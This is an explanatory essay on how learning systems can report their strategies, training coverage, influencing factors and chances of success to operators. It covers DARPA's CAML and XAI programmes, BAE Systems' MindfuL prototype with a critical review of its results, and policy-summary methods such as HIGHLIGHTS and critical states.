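# How Learning Systems Can Explain Their Strategy and the Limits of Their Training to the People Who Use Them

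## What should a learning system tell its operator?

A learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples or practice, not from rules written by a programmer. These systems steer vehicles, recognise objects in images, play games and answer questions in ordinary language. An operator is a person who assigns work to the system, supervises it or acts on its output. Operators usually cannot see how the system approaches a task or the limits of its training, and research in machine learning and robotics tries to make systems report both.

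*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a typical situation in which a search-and-rescue team has to get supplies across dangerous ground after a disaster and has semi-autonomous robots that could carry them. The team must choose safe delivery points, how much autonomy to give each robot, and when a person should take over the controls. It bases these choices on its own impression of what the robots can do. If the team overestimates a robot's abilities, it may send the robot somewhere it cannot handle.

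An operator can learn less from a single accuracy figure than it seems, because the figure depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the robot's camera software must tell people from objects, and it got 961 of 1,000 test images right. If it made 9 mistakes on 900 daylight images and 30 on 100 night images, its accuracy was 99% by day and 70% by night. The overall figure of 96.1% is the average of the two, weighted by how many images of each kind the testers happened to collect (0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 70%). A team that sets out after dark should expect 70%. Splitting the record by day and night would fix this example, but it would not help with smoke or floodwater if no tester included them.

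Watching the robot work is not a safe substitute. People who see a colleague do one task are good at guessing what else the colleague can do. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that this skill does not carry over to machines, which succeed and fail in ways no human would. The paper defines competence as the skills and behaviours that an evaluator expects from a system if it is to do its tasks well enough, so the same robot can be competent for one team but not for another that accepts fewer broken crates.

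### How a trained system comes by its behaviour

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. The units' outputs for a given input are called the network's activations. During training, the network processes many examples, called the training data, and the weights are adjusted slightly after each batch to bring its outputs closer to the wanted ones. What the network learns is spread over thousands or billions of weights, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "slow down on gravel", so nobody can simply print out the network's method.

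A system that acts, such as a robot or a game player, often learns by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system, called an agent, tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward for good results. It learns a policy, a rule π that gives an action a = π(s) for each situation s (or a probability for each available action). Training adjusts π to maximize the average total reward, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, over an attempt.

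*Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths*, from the robotics and AI company Charles River Analytics, describes a small experiment in which an agent learned to cross a simple grid world with obstacles, on normal and on slippery ground. The agent took the shortest path on normal ground but kept well clear of the obstacles when the ground was slippery. The team could recover these habits from its paths over many trials, which fell into clusters, one for each habit. In this field, a strategy is a habit of this kind, described at a level a person can follow.

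Problems start when an agent meets conditions it didn't train in. Its policy returns an action for any input, and the output doesn't show whether the input resembles anything in training. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data met in use a distribution shift. A self-driving car trained in California faces one when it drives in snow or its camera lens is dirty. A system's training coverage is the extent to which its training included the situations in its present task.

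### The four missing statements

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. *CAML*, the web page of its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, lists four things that state-of-the-art learning systems could not communicate: their task strategies, how complete their training is for a given task, what may influence their actions, and how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions.

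DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, which republishes the programme's 2019 call for proposals, gives a self-driving car's rule "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly" as an example of a task strategy. An operator who knows this rule can work out before the car sets off that it will be late if the only route is unpaved.

Whether a system's training is complete depends on the task. A delivery robot with thousands of hours on dry streets has nearly complete training for a dry city and almost none for a flooded one. To be useful, the system should tell its operator how its training compares with the task, rather than only how many hours it trained.

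An influencing factor is a feature of the situation that changes what the system does or how well it does it. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) gives the example of a simulated car whose network may misjudge the distance to an embankment in the dark. The network's training images included night scenes, so this is different from missing training, though the two are easy to confuse. A system can do worse in a condition even after plenty of practice in it.

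Operators would probably ask first how likely the system is to succeed. DARPA's 2019 programme announcement, *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*, gives the example of a rider who must choose between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car's report gives 90% accuracy at telling a person from an object in these conditions and more than 1,000 completed runs, while the other's gives 99% accuracy and fewer than 100 runs.

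The announcement leaves the choice to the rider. If each run is treated as an independent trial and the second car made one mistake in 99 trials, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 94% to almost 100%. For the first car, with 100 mistakes in 1,000 trials, the interval is about 88% to 92%. The small sample alone is therefore no reason to prefer the first car. But the second car's few runs may have missed hard rain or unlit roads, which could count against it, and the rider can learn little about that from the number of runs. The rider needs the statement on training coverage to interpret the statement on success.

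A forecast of success can also become outdated during a job. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir tested this in a simulated delivery task, with 100 attempts for each method. One version of the agent estimated its chances for each of three goals at the start and chose the best. Another also recomputed its chances whenever its observations differed enough from its predictions. The two did equally well when the obstacles were fixed, but when the obstacles moved ten steps into the run, the version that recomputed made significantly more deliveries. No human operator took part, so the study tested whether updated estimates help the agent choose its own goals, not whether people make good use of them.

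### From explainable AI to competency awareness

DARPA worked on a related problem in its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme (XAI), which it formulated in 2015 and under which it funded research from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list the questions a user should be able to answer: why the system did this and not something else, when it succeeds and when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct its errors. Eleven teams built systems to help users answer these questions, and another team studied the psychology of explanation.

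A local explanation answers "Why did you do that?" for a single decision, for example that the car braked because of the shape at the kerb. To answer "When do you fail?", the system has to give a global explanation, which describes how it behaves across situations. Local explanations don't necessarily add up to a global one, because the operator sees only the decisions that happened to come up.

Either sort of explanation can be wrong about the system. An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what actually produced the behaviour. The risk of an unfaithful explanation is greatest with what Gunning and Aha call model induction, in which researchers treat the trained system as a black box, observe its inputs and outputs, and fit a simpler, readable model to them. The readable model may match the original on nearly every case and still give the wrong reasons. For example, it might attribute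 braking to pedestrians when the network actually responds to the zebra crossings where they usually stand. The operator would discover the error only when a pedestrian crossed elsewhere and the car did not brake.

Israelsen and colleagues see a further gap in work on explainability. The methods usually assume that the system can do its assigned job, so they don't help anyone decide whether to give it the job. That question became the focus of Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), which DARPA announced on 31 January 2019. In its call for proposals, DARPA argued that learning systems and their surroundings had grown so complex that end users could no longer realistically rely on conventional testing and validation.

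The call divided the research into three areas. The first was a memory of experience, a record of the conditions a system has met, including those no designer listed in advance. The second was analysing the system's behaviour to identify its strategies and what they depend on. The third was combining the first two into competency statements that people can understand. The call set out three years of research, followed by a final year of demonstrations on military platforms.

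Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* reported contracts from September and October 2019: $4.7 million for SRI International, $6 million for Raytheon BBN Technologies, $5.4 million for Teledyne Scientific & Imaging and $4.9 million for BAE Systems. The magazine put the total at $20.9 million. Its list is incomplete, because CAML also funded Charles River Analytics' work on strategies.

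DARPA's page now marks the programme as complete and gives no findings. The public results come from the contractors and are patchy. BAE Systems has published scores for its MindfuL software. SRI has published a method for analysing the competence of reinforcement-learning agents, which Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) describe in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), which acknowledges the same DARPA contract as Charles River's project, describes a robot that learns to predict where its own perception will fail and plans its route accordingly. It had over 80% fewer navigation failures than earlier competence-aware planners that lacked such predictions. Again, the robot rather than an operator uses the information.

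Raytheon BBN and Teledyne seem to have published no results. Raytheon (2020) is a press release describing a planned system that would learn through repeated play in something like a video game, record the conditions and strategies behind its successes, and then advise users in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The release's sample statement repeats the 90% and the 1,000 runs from DARPA's announcement, so these figures are illustrative, not measured.

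Since the programme ended, researchers have also asked this question about other kinds of system. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports training language models to assess their own problem-solving ability while preserving that ability.

### What an explanation may change, and how to test it

CAML and XAI differed on what counts as success. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* reports that CAML would evaluate how accurately a machine communicates its competence, not how people perceive it. For XAI, Gunning and Aha hold that researchers can assess an explanation only by how it helps its users, which requires psychological experiments. Both checks are necessary because operators can misread an accurate report, and can also be misled by a false one that they find clear and convincing.

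An explanation may change what people say they understand, what they can predict, how much they trust the system, and how well they decide. These four outcomes are easy to confuse. The XAI evaluation framework had measures for all of them, from ratings of clarity and usefulness to performance on the task.

Self-reported understanding is the easiest evidence to collect and the weakest. A fluent explanation can leave people feeling that they understand a system when they are no better at predicting what it will do next. To test their predictions, experimenters show participants a new situation, ask for the agent's next action, and compare the answers with what the agent does. Anyone would guess that a robot goes round a boulder, so the informative situations are those where common sense gives the wrong answer, such as when a robot makes a wide detour to avoid ground that only its sensors register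 as slippery. A comparison group that gets no explanation shows how often people guess correctly without one.

In a related test, participants read a description of an agent, or watch a few selected clips of it, and then choose which of several agents it is. With four agents, guessing gives 25%. The test measures whether the description is specific enough to tell one policy from another, but not whether it covers what an operator most needs to know. For example, participants could tell two agents apart by their preferred routes without learning that both have the same dangerous weakness in fog.

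Operators also need more than accurate predictions of a system's behavior to make good decisions. An operator may know exactly which path a robot will take without knowing whether it will survive the trip. Experimenters test decisions directly by giving participants a system's advice, with or without an explanation, and letting them accept or overrule it. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, so a good experiment must include some wrong advice and report results for right and wrong advice separately.

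Trust on its own is an ambiguous result because more of it can improve or worsen an operator's decisions. Suppose an operator must choose between two options, one of them correct, and follows 70% of a system's advice without knowing which advice is good. If the system is right 80% of the time, the operator decides correctly in 62% of cases. If an explanation then raises acceptance to 90%, for good and bad advice alike, correct decisions rise to 74%, although the operator has learned nothing about when the system fails. With a system that is right only 40% of the time, the same rise in acceptance lowers correct decisions from 46% to 42%.

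The plan for the XAI evaluations included four conditions: the new system with full explanations, the same system with none, the same system with partial explanations, and a conventional state-of-the-art system without explanations. Comparing the first two isolates the effect of the explanations, and the partial condition helps show which components produce that effect. The conventional system is included because a more explainable model may be less accurate, and an operator might do better with an opaque system that makes fewer mistakes.

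## How did one prototype report strategy, coverage and influences together?

Suppose an intelligence analyst has to search 1,000 images for aircraft with the help of a trained network. Allen (2021), in *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection*, uses this example to explain MindfuL, the software that BAE Systems developed under its CAML contract. MindfuL finds 100 images unlike anything in the network's training data and flags them for the analyst. Of the other 900, it flags 10 that the network will probably get wrong. The network handles the remaining 890, but the analyst can still check any of them. Each is shown with the condition that mattered (such as "airport") and the network's strategy (such as "looked for wings").

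Julia Filiberti Allen, the project's principal investigator, made up the numbers and labels, but the example shows how an operator could use all four of the statements DARPA asked for. Allen designed MindfuL's parts and a team from BAE Systems and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built them, so the results are the developers' own. The results come from two simulated tasks. In a pursuit game, Allen looked for strategies in the activations of a reinforcement-learning agent. The team then tried the whole system on a network that detects obstacles for a ground robot.

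### Strategies in a pursuit game

In the game, an agent chases a moving target across a flat area and wins if it gets within 50 metres. It loses if the target gets more than 1,200 metres away or if 500 one-second steps go by. The target doesn't try to escape and holds a nearly constant course, but its top speed can be four times the agent's. The agent has only noisy measurements of the target's position.

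At every step the agent's network receives 18 numbers giving the estimated positions and velocities of both players and the uncertainty about the target. It passes them through layers of 400 and 300 units and outputs a change of heading and an acceleration. Allen trained the network on 30,000 games. In 5,000 further games the agent made more than twice as many captures as a simple program that always steered straight at the target, so it had evidently learned to aim for where the target was going.

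Allen first looked for strategies by eye. She drew the paths of 17 successful chases and found five types, though some paths fitted none of them. In an "L-shaped" chase, for instance, the agent approaches at right angles to the target's course, then turns about 90 degrees and closes in. In a "race", it runs alongside the target until it catches up.

To find such types automatically, Allen used the network's activations instead of the paths. The two hidden layers and the output have 702 units in total, which produce 351,000 numbers per game over 500 steps. Since no one can compare lists that long by reading them, Allen used UMAP, a method that reduces each list to a few coordinates (here, two) and is designed to keep similar lists close together.

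UMAP first links each game to its nearest neighbours, in this case the 100 games with the most similar activations. A link between two games has the weight

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρ) / σ),

where d is the distance between the two lists of activations. UMAP chooses ρ and σ separately for each game, so that every game has at least one strong link and the weights fade at a rate that suits how crowded its neighbourhood is. It then places all the games on a flat map and moves them about until the links on the map match the original ones as closely as possible. The axes of the map have no meaning, only the distances between points.

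A second method, k-means, divided the map into clusters. It picks k random points as centres, assigns every game to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its games, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The user has to choose k, the number of clusters. Allen looked for the point where adding clusters stopped making them much tighter, which narrowed k to between 9 and 14. She chose 13 because those clusters separated wins from losses most cleanly.

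She then looked through the games in each cluster and named what she saw. One cluster held "head-on approaches" and another "L-shaped maneuvers", and the agent had won every game in both. She had already spotted the L-shaped chases by eye, so finding them again in the activations is some evidence that the method finds real patterns. She labeled a third cluster "Large distance traveled, no capture", which describes how the games ended more than how the agent played them.

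Allen concludes that anyone who knows the agent's strategy can estimate its chances of winning. But the clusters match the outcomes partly because she used the outcomes to choose the number of clusters. She did not check whether the clusters also separate wins from losses in new games.

Allen also ran the same procedure on the agent's actions alone, which come to 1,000 numbers per game, and every resulting cluster mixed wins with losses. She takes this to show that the network's "thought processes" reveal more than its behaviour does. A simpler explanation may be that the activation clusters sort games by difficulty as much as by strategy. Activations carry information about the network's inputs, including the target's position and speed, and a slow target straight ahead is easy to catch. Allen's maps support this, since games with similar starting angles, distances and target speeds lie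 close together. Running the procedure on the 18 inputs would have shown how much the activations add, but she reports no such test.

The length of the games raises a similar doubt. The figure of 351,000 is based on 500 steps per game, but a game ends as soon as the agent makes a capture. If the analysis padded shorter games with zeros, for example, the map could partly reflect how long each game lasted.

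Allen assigned each game to a strategy only after it had ended, so even a perfect set of clusters would have come too late to help an operator during the game. She imagines a human teammate who knows that the agent is playing an L-shaped chase and can prepare for the sharp turn. The software would have to recognise the strategy from the first part of the game to make this possible, which Allen left to future work.

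### Does commitment predict winning?

Allen also wanted to measure how firmly the agent kept to one strategy, which she calls commitment. She supposed that strongly fluctuating activations resemble a person's indecision and lead to worse play. Her measure uses Shannon entropy, which expresses how evenly something is spread over a set of possibilities. Let p_t be the share of a unit's total activity in a game that falls at time t. The unit's entropy is then

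H = −Σ p_t ln p_t,

summed over the sampled times. Allen added up the entropies of all 702 units and took the negative of the total:

commitment = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H₇₀₂).

She calculated the total from many starting times in each game and used the largest, which is always the total for the whole game. Wins had significantly higher commitment than losses by distance (p = 2 × 10⁻⁸) and losses by time-out (p = 0.001). All games with a commitment above −342 were wins.

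But the link with winning could arise because H has fewer terms to sum in short games. A unit that stays on at a steady level, sampled every 20 seconds, gives 25 samples in a 500-second game, so H = ln 25, or about 3.22. In a game that ends in a capture after 200 seconds, the same unit gives 10 samples, so H = ln 10, or about 2.30. The unit did the same thing in both games, yet the shorter one counts as more committed. Games that end in a capture are shorter than time-outs, which last the full 500 seconds. Allen notes that the measured volatility falls towards the end of a game because fewer steps remain to be counted.

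Losses by distance also end early, so game length may not explain why they score lower than wins. Comparing wins and losses of equal length would settle this, but Allen doesn't report such a comparison.

Entropy is also a flawed measure of indecision because it does not depend on the order of events. Suppose a unit flickers, turning on in every other sample, for 13 of the 25. Its entropy is ln 13, about 2.56, which is lower than the 3.22 of the unit that stayed on throughout, so the flickering unit counts as more committed. Allen also tried the standard deviation, a more usual measure of fluctuation, and found that it hardly differed between wins and losses. Commitment probably measures something other than wavering.

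Two of the clusters would have misled an operator who relied on commitment to judge performance. In one, the agent followed jagged paths and had low commitment, but won every game. In the other, it had high commitment and ran in straight lines after targets it could not catch, and it lost many games. *Uncovering Strategies and Commitment Through Machine Learning System Introspection* (2023), a peer-reviewed article on the same game, repeats the claim that higher commitment accompanies better performance.

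### How MindfuL measures familiarity

The second task is closer to one an operator might assign. A simulated robot drives through a virtual landscape, and a network classifies the way ahead as "blocked" or "free" from each camera image. The network is a version of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network, with a new final layer for these two answers. The correct answers come from a simulated laser scanner, and the way counts as blocked if there is an obstacle within six metres.

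MindfuL works alongside this network. Once the network is trained, MindfuL needs only the same sensor data, according to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust*. BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust* (2020) announced the first release, which dealt with coverage. It could detect when a system met an environment it had not been trained for.

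To compare a new image with thousands of old ones, MindfuL needs a short description of each. It uses a topic model, a technique developed for sorting text. Words such as "goal", "referee" and "league" often occur together, so a topic model groups them into a topic and describes each document as a mixture of topics. MindfuL treats each image as a document, and its words are small visual features, such as corners and patches of contrast, along with their position in the picture. One image might be 70% topic 1, 20% topic 2 and 10% topic 3.

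MindfuL's model, a hierarchical Dirichlet process, determines the number of topics from the data. The usual analogy is a restaurant with unlimited tables. Guest number i joins a table of n people with probability n / (α + i − 1) and starts a new table with probability α / (α + i − 1). If α is 1 and six of the first nine guests share a table, the tenth joins them with probability 6/10 and sits alone with probability 1/10. New items are more likely to join large groups, but an unusual item can still start a new one, and a larger α makes this more likely. A second layer of the same process gives all images a common set of topics. MindfuL freezes this set after training, so that "topic 9" keeps its meaning when new images come in.

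Allen reports that the short descriptions take up less than 1/40,000 of the space of the raw sensor data, so a year of experience fits into two terabytes. These descriptions are MindfuL's version of the memory of experience in DARPA's call.

To see how far a new image differs from a stored one, MindfuL calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their mixtures. If P is the mixture of the new image and Q that of the stored one, then

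D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

with one term for each topic x. Identical mixtures give 0. Suppose the new image has the mixture (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a stored image has (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The three terms are 0.108, −0.081 and 0, and the divergence is about 0.03. Against a stored image with the mixture (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) the terms are 1.362, 0.139 and −0.208, which add up to about 1.29. MindfuL would treat the first stored image as a much closer match.

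It then counts the stored images that are close enough to the new one to be called similar. One of Allen's screens shows a count of 8,312 similar training images and labels the situation "familiar" and "suitable". The count depends heavily on the cut-off for similarity, and Allen doesn't give its value.

The figure of 8,312 also calls for caution because the images are frames from a robot's drive, and Allen shows that the topic mixtures change only slightly from one frame to the next. A robot that passes the same wall slowly may record hundreds of nearly identical images of it. A count of separate drives or places would be more informative, since an operator who reads "8,312 similar images" as 8,312 separate experiences would greatly overestimate the training.

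Allen tested the familiarity measure mainly by looking at its results. Stored images with a low divergence from a sample image looked like it, and those with a high divergence did not. The robot also took roughly the same route under ten conditions, including rain, snow and night, and the night images stood out clearly from most of the others.

The team also simulated a fault in which the camera fell out of its housing. The number of similar experiences dropped from about 10,000 to about 200. MindfuL didn't need a list of camera faults, because the picture from a displaced camera looks unlike the training data. But this was one drastic fault, and a thin film of dust on the lens would be harder to detect. Allen also doesn't report how often the software raises false alarms.

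MindfuL may also rate an image as familiar when the obstacle network's training didn't cover it well, because MindfuL's topics summarise visual features and the network may respond to different ones. The most useful test would have checked whether the network makes more mistakes on images that MindfuL rates as unfamiliar. Allen had suitable data, because the network did much worse on a set of test images with new obstacles, but she doesn't report how familiar MindfuL rated those images.

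### Strategies for a network that looks at single images

For the obstacle network, the team repeated the clustering procedure from the pursuit game, but with no series of steps to record, because each image is a separate case. Allen took the 4,096 activations in the network's second-to-last layer, reduced them to a map with UMAP and divided the map into 11 clusters. She could give nine of the clusters labels that made sense to people. One contained night images with very few visible features, and she labeled others "shadow detection" and "red objects/wall".

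Most of these labels describe what is in the pictures, and it is doubtful whether they describe strategies. From a label like "looked for wings", an analyst would learn what the network bases its answer on and could predict trouble with an aircraft whose wings are under a hangar roof. From "night", the analyst learns only that the network's activations are similar for dark images. "Shadow detection" does sound like a method, but whoever chose the name had seen a group of images with shadows in them, and the network may have responded to something else in those images. The team could have tested this by removing the shadows from some images and checking whether the network's answers changed. Allen reports no such experiment, so the labels remain guesses about how the network works.

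MindfuL uses a second network to predict a new image's strategy from its topics, rather than reading it directly from the activations. This network predicted the right cluster for 30,561 of 48,000 images, or 64%. Allen compares this with an 11% chance of guessing right, although one in 11 is 9%. Either gap is wide, but a fairer baseline would be the accuracy of always choosing the largest cluster, which could be well above 9% if the clusters differ in size. The number of images is also close to the 48,034 in the training set. If they are the same images, the 64% is weak evidence of how well the network would do on new ones.

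The team could raise the score by using fewer clusters. The score reached 73% with six clusters, and Allen estimates it would be about 85% if similar clusters were merged into four. She preferred the 11 clusters because four broad groups would tell a user very little.

New images were also difficult because UMAP builds its map from one set of data and is poor at fitting later data into it. Allen notes that some new images looked to people as if they belonged to a different strategy from the "true" one the map assigned. A prediction for these images may therefore be wrong even if it matches the map and is scored as correct.

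### Predicting when the network will be right

Another part of MindfuL predicts whether the obstacle network's answer is correct, using the image's topics and the network's own estimate of how likely the way is to be blocked. On the training images, the obstacle network was right 96% of the time (45,951 of 48,034), and MindfuL correctly predicted whether it was right for 98.8% of the images. This is a real improvement over always predicting "correct", which would have scored 96%.

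On the test images, the obstacle network's accuracy fell to 69%. The test set had a different range of obstacles, some of them new, and Allen thinks the network was also fitted too closely to its training data. An operator would want MindfuL in this kind of situation, but its predictions were now right for only 68% of the images.

Allen calls this much better than chance, which she puts at 50%, but that baseline is too low. If both figures concern the same test set, always answering "correct" would have scored about 69%, slightly more than MindfuL did.

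A predictor with 68% accuracy can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. Suppose the network gets 690 of 1,000 test images right and 310 wrong. A predictor that flags 200 of the errors and 210 of the correct answers is right about 680 images, so its accuracy is 68%. If a person checks every flagged image, the network is right on 480 of the remaining 590, or 81%. A predictor that flags only 10 of the errors and 20 of the correct answers is also 68% accurate, but the network is right on only 69% of the images left unflagged. An operator therefore needs to know the share of errors that MindfuL catches and the number of false alarms, which can't be worked out from accuracy alone.

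Both parts of the 1,000-image example now look less certain. The selection of the 10 images with low expected performance is only as reliable as these predictions, which were excellent on familiar images but poor where the obstacles had changed. In principle, the familiarity check should make up for this by sending unusual images to a person before anyone relies on a prediction, but Allen doesn't report whether it would have done so for the test images.

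### From topics to reasons

MindfuL also identifies the conditions behind its predictions. It uses SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, here mainly the topics. Allen gives an example of what a user might eventually read: if the topic "airport" is strong in an image, the machine uses the strategy "looked for wings" and has a predicted performance of 95%.

The results were less clear. The obstacle network's own estimate had the most influence on the performance predictions, while the topics differed little in their influence. A high estimate that the way was blocked made the system more likely to predict a correct answer. Allen singled out topic 7, which was strong in images with unusual lighting and in some taken right in front of a blank wall. A warning about such images could help an operator.

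For the "shadow detection" strategy, topics 0, 16 and 19 counted in favour and topics 1 and 15 counted against. Topic 0 was associated with a concrete barrier and topic 19 with buildings, but the images for topic 16 had nothing in common that a person could see. Topics 1 and 15 were associated with dark images. Allen finds it intuitive that darkness helps distinguish shadow detection from the other strategies. But it would have seemed just as intuitive if dark images had counted in favour of a strategy with that name, so the agreement with intuition is weak evidence.

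These values also explain MindfuL rather than the obstacle network, which is the system the operator cares about. They show which topics affected MindfuL's prediction about the network. The network never receives any topics, so the reasons may be unfaithful to it even when the predictions are right. For example, MindfuL might name a building when the real cause of the trouble was the building's shade.

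People had to supply most of the topics' meaning. AlexNet's original labels helped a little, for instance by attaching the word "volcano" to a topic that was strong in a simulated lava landscape. Someone then spent about four and a half hours labelling images with conditions that an expert thought might matter, such as "dark", "building close" and "object off to left side", and MindfuL passed these labels on to the topics. An expert can list only the conditions they think of, so a topic that reflects an unexpected influence may have only a number. Allen argues that even a numbered topic is useful, because a user can compare the cases in which topic 16, for example, was strong and look for a pattern. That is reasonable for a developer with time to study the images, but much less helpful to someone who has to decide within seconds whether to take over from a robot.

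### What reaches the operator

While the robot is driving, MindfuL shows the user an image, the number of similar experiences, the predicted strategy and performance, and a short statement in English. It ends with a recommendation either to continue or to override the machine. In one of Allen's scenes, the robot drives through rain and comes close to a building on its left, and the predicted performance drops to 51%. A separate screen lets users review earlier experiences and label them.

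BAE Systems' sample statements were more readable than this display. In one, the software reports that a system has navigated obstacles in rain only 100 times, with 80% accuracy, and recommends a manual override. To produce such a sentence, MindfuL must link a mixture of topics to rain. Avionics International gives ordinary words as examples of topics ("dark", "rain" and "shiny"), but the developers Babko-Malaya, Planer and Li (2023) later wrote in *Assigning semantic meaning to machine derived competency controlling topics* that the conditions "don't map directly into human level concepts" and that this limits the usefulness of the approach. They propose ways to automatically generate labels that an operator would understand.

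All the results in Allen's dissertation come from simulations, although BAE Systems had planned to demonstrate the software on prototype hardware as well in 2020. Simulated rain and walls are more uniform than real ones, so real images could be harder for both the obstacle network and the software that evaluates it.

No operator took part either. Allen writes that a new assessment every two seconds is faster than users would want, but doesn't mention asking any. She left it to future work to ask image analysts which information they find useful and to evaluate users' experience. No such study of MindfuL seems to have appeared since. The 1,000-image example could easily be turned into one. Some analysts would search the images with MindfuL's flags and others without them, and the experimenters would record how many aircraft each group missed and how long each took.

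## How can a strategy be shown through examples of behaviour?

Allen named MindfuL's strategies after looking through the games in each cluster. An operator could instead watch the agent directly, but nobody has time to watch 5,000 games. A policy summary is a global explanation made up of a short selection of clips. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends medical treatments. Before relying on the program, a doctor can look at a summary that shows several different patients and the treatment the program would choose for each.

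Amir and colleagues want a summary to cover the situations that interest its user without taking long to watch. The right clips depend on the user's purpose, since someone choosing between two robots needs different ones from someone about to work alongside a robot. The user also needs some idea of how often each situation comes up, which a handful of clips can't show without further information.

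### Finding the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced a method that resembles the videos sports scouts use to judge a player. It leaves out the long stretches in which little depends on what the agent does. To find the remaining moments, it uses the agent's Q-values. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent expects after taking action a in situation, or state, s. HIGHLIGHTS scores each state by the gap between its largest and smallest Q-values:

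I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where the maximum and minimum run over all the actions available in s.

Amir and Amir tried this on Ms. Pac-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Suppose the character is at a crossing with no ghost nearby, and the Q-values for the four directions are 820, 816, 812 and 812. The score is 820 − 812 = 8, because every direction is nearly as good as the best one. At another crossing, a ghost is immediately to the left. The Q-value for going left is 160, and the other three are 800, 780 and 780. The score is 800 − 160 = 640, because going left would lose most of the reward the agent expects.

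To make a summary, the program runs the agent (for 50 games in the experiments) and scores every state the agent passes through, keeping the five highest-scoring states so far. For each one, it saves a 40-step clip that ends ten steps after the chosen state, so viewers can see how the agent got into the situation and what happened next.

After choosing a state, the program skips the next 50 steps so that the clips don't overlap. But scores tend to rise as a ghost closes in, so the program may choose a state early in the chase and then skip the most dangerous one. Viewers will still see that state if it comes within ten steps after the chosen one.

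The five highest scores may also belong to five almost identical escapes. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, avoids this by comparing a new state only with the most similar one already in the summary. Suppose the summary has four escapes that score about 640 and one clip scoring 300 in which the character eats a power pellet (which lets it eat ghosts for a while). The agent then makes another escape that scores 650. The basic method would drop the power pellet clip because it has the lowest score. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would instead drop the escape most similar to the new one and keep the only clip of different behaviour.

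### Other ways to score a state

The gap between the best and worst Q-values depends on an action the agent may never take. An agent that has hardly tried an action estimates its value poorly, and the estimate may be arbitrarily low. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, which used a version of Ms. Pac-Man with nine joystick actions. Two of their three agents clearly avoided certain actions, so the researchers used the gap between the best and second-best Q-values instead.

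Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting at random there would turn out much worse than acting well. To measure this, they subtract the average Q-value of the state's actions from the largest and check whether the result exceeds a threshold. They also describe a version that replaces Q-values with the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, which is low when the policy strongly prefers a few actions. This version only works if training has encouraged the agent to act randomly wherever the choice makes little difference, because otherwise the policy may be equally decisive everywhere. Huang and colleagues trained their agents this way and still found the Q-values more reliable.

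The three scores can rank the same states quite differently, as in these invented examples:

| Situation | Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghost nearby | 820, 816, 812, 812 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| One bad move | 800, 780, 780, 160 | 640 | 170 | 20 |
| One good move | 800, 160, 160, 160 | 640 | 480 | 640 |
| Two equally good moves | 800, 800, 160, 160 | 640 | 320 | 0 |

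HIGHLIGHTS gives the same score to a state with one bad move and a state with one good move, although an agent that acted at random would usually survive the former and usually die in the latter. The gap to the second-best action separates these two cases, but it drops to zero when there are two equally good ways out. This may be a problem in the nine-action game, where Huber and colleagues point out that "left" and "up-left" often have the same effect. A state with a single escape route could therefore have two nearly equal Q-values and get a score close to zero.

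### What the clips leave out

All these scores come from the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose a self-driving car has never learned that red lights matter. At a red light, the true values of stopping and driving on might be 800 and 160, but the car's Q-values are 800 and 795. The state scores 5, so the summary will probably contain no red lights, and the operator won't see the car's worst fault. Amir and Amir recognise that a poor agent may not pick out the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the scores of several agents.

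Huang and colleagues propose that the operator look for such gaps by going through a car's critical states and comparing them with their own idea of what is critical. The car may do the wrong thing in one of these states, treat a harmless situation such as an empty pedestrian crossing as critical, or have no red light among its critical states. The operator can then refuse to use the car, or use it and be ready to take over at red lights.

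Huang and colleagues tested how people respond to these errors with 72 online participants and the game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They assembled the sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error in each. One group saw only the statement that the policy wins 95% of its games. Participants who saw the paddle make a wrong move trusted the policy much less than those who saw a correct set, but neither a missing critical state nor an unnecessary one significantly lowered trust. Participants showed a weak tendency to take control more often after these errors (p = 0.11).

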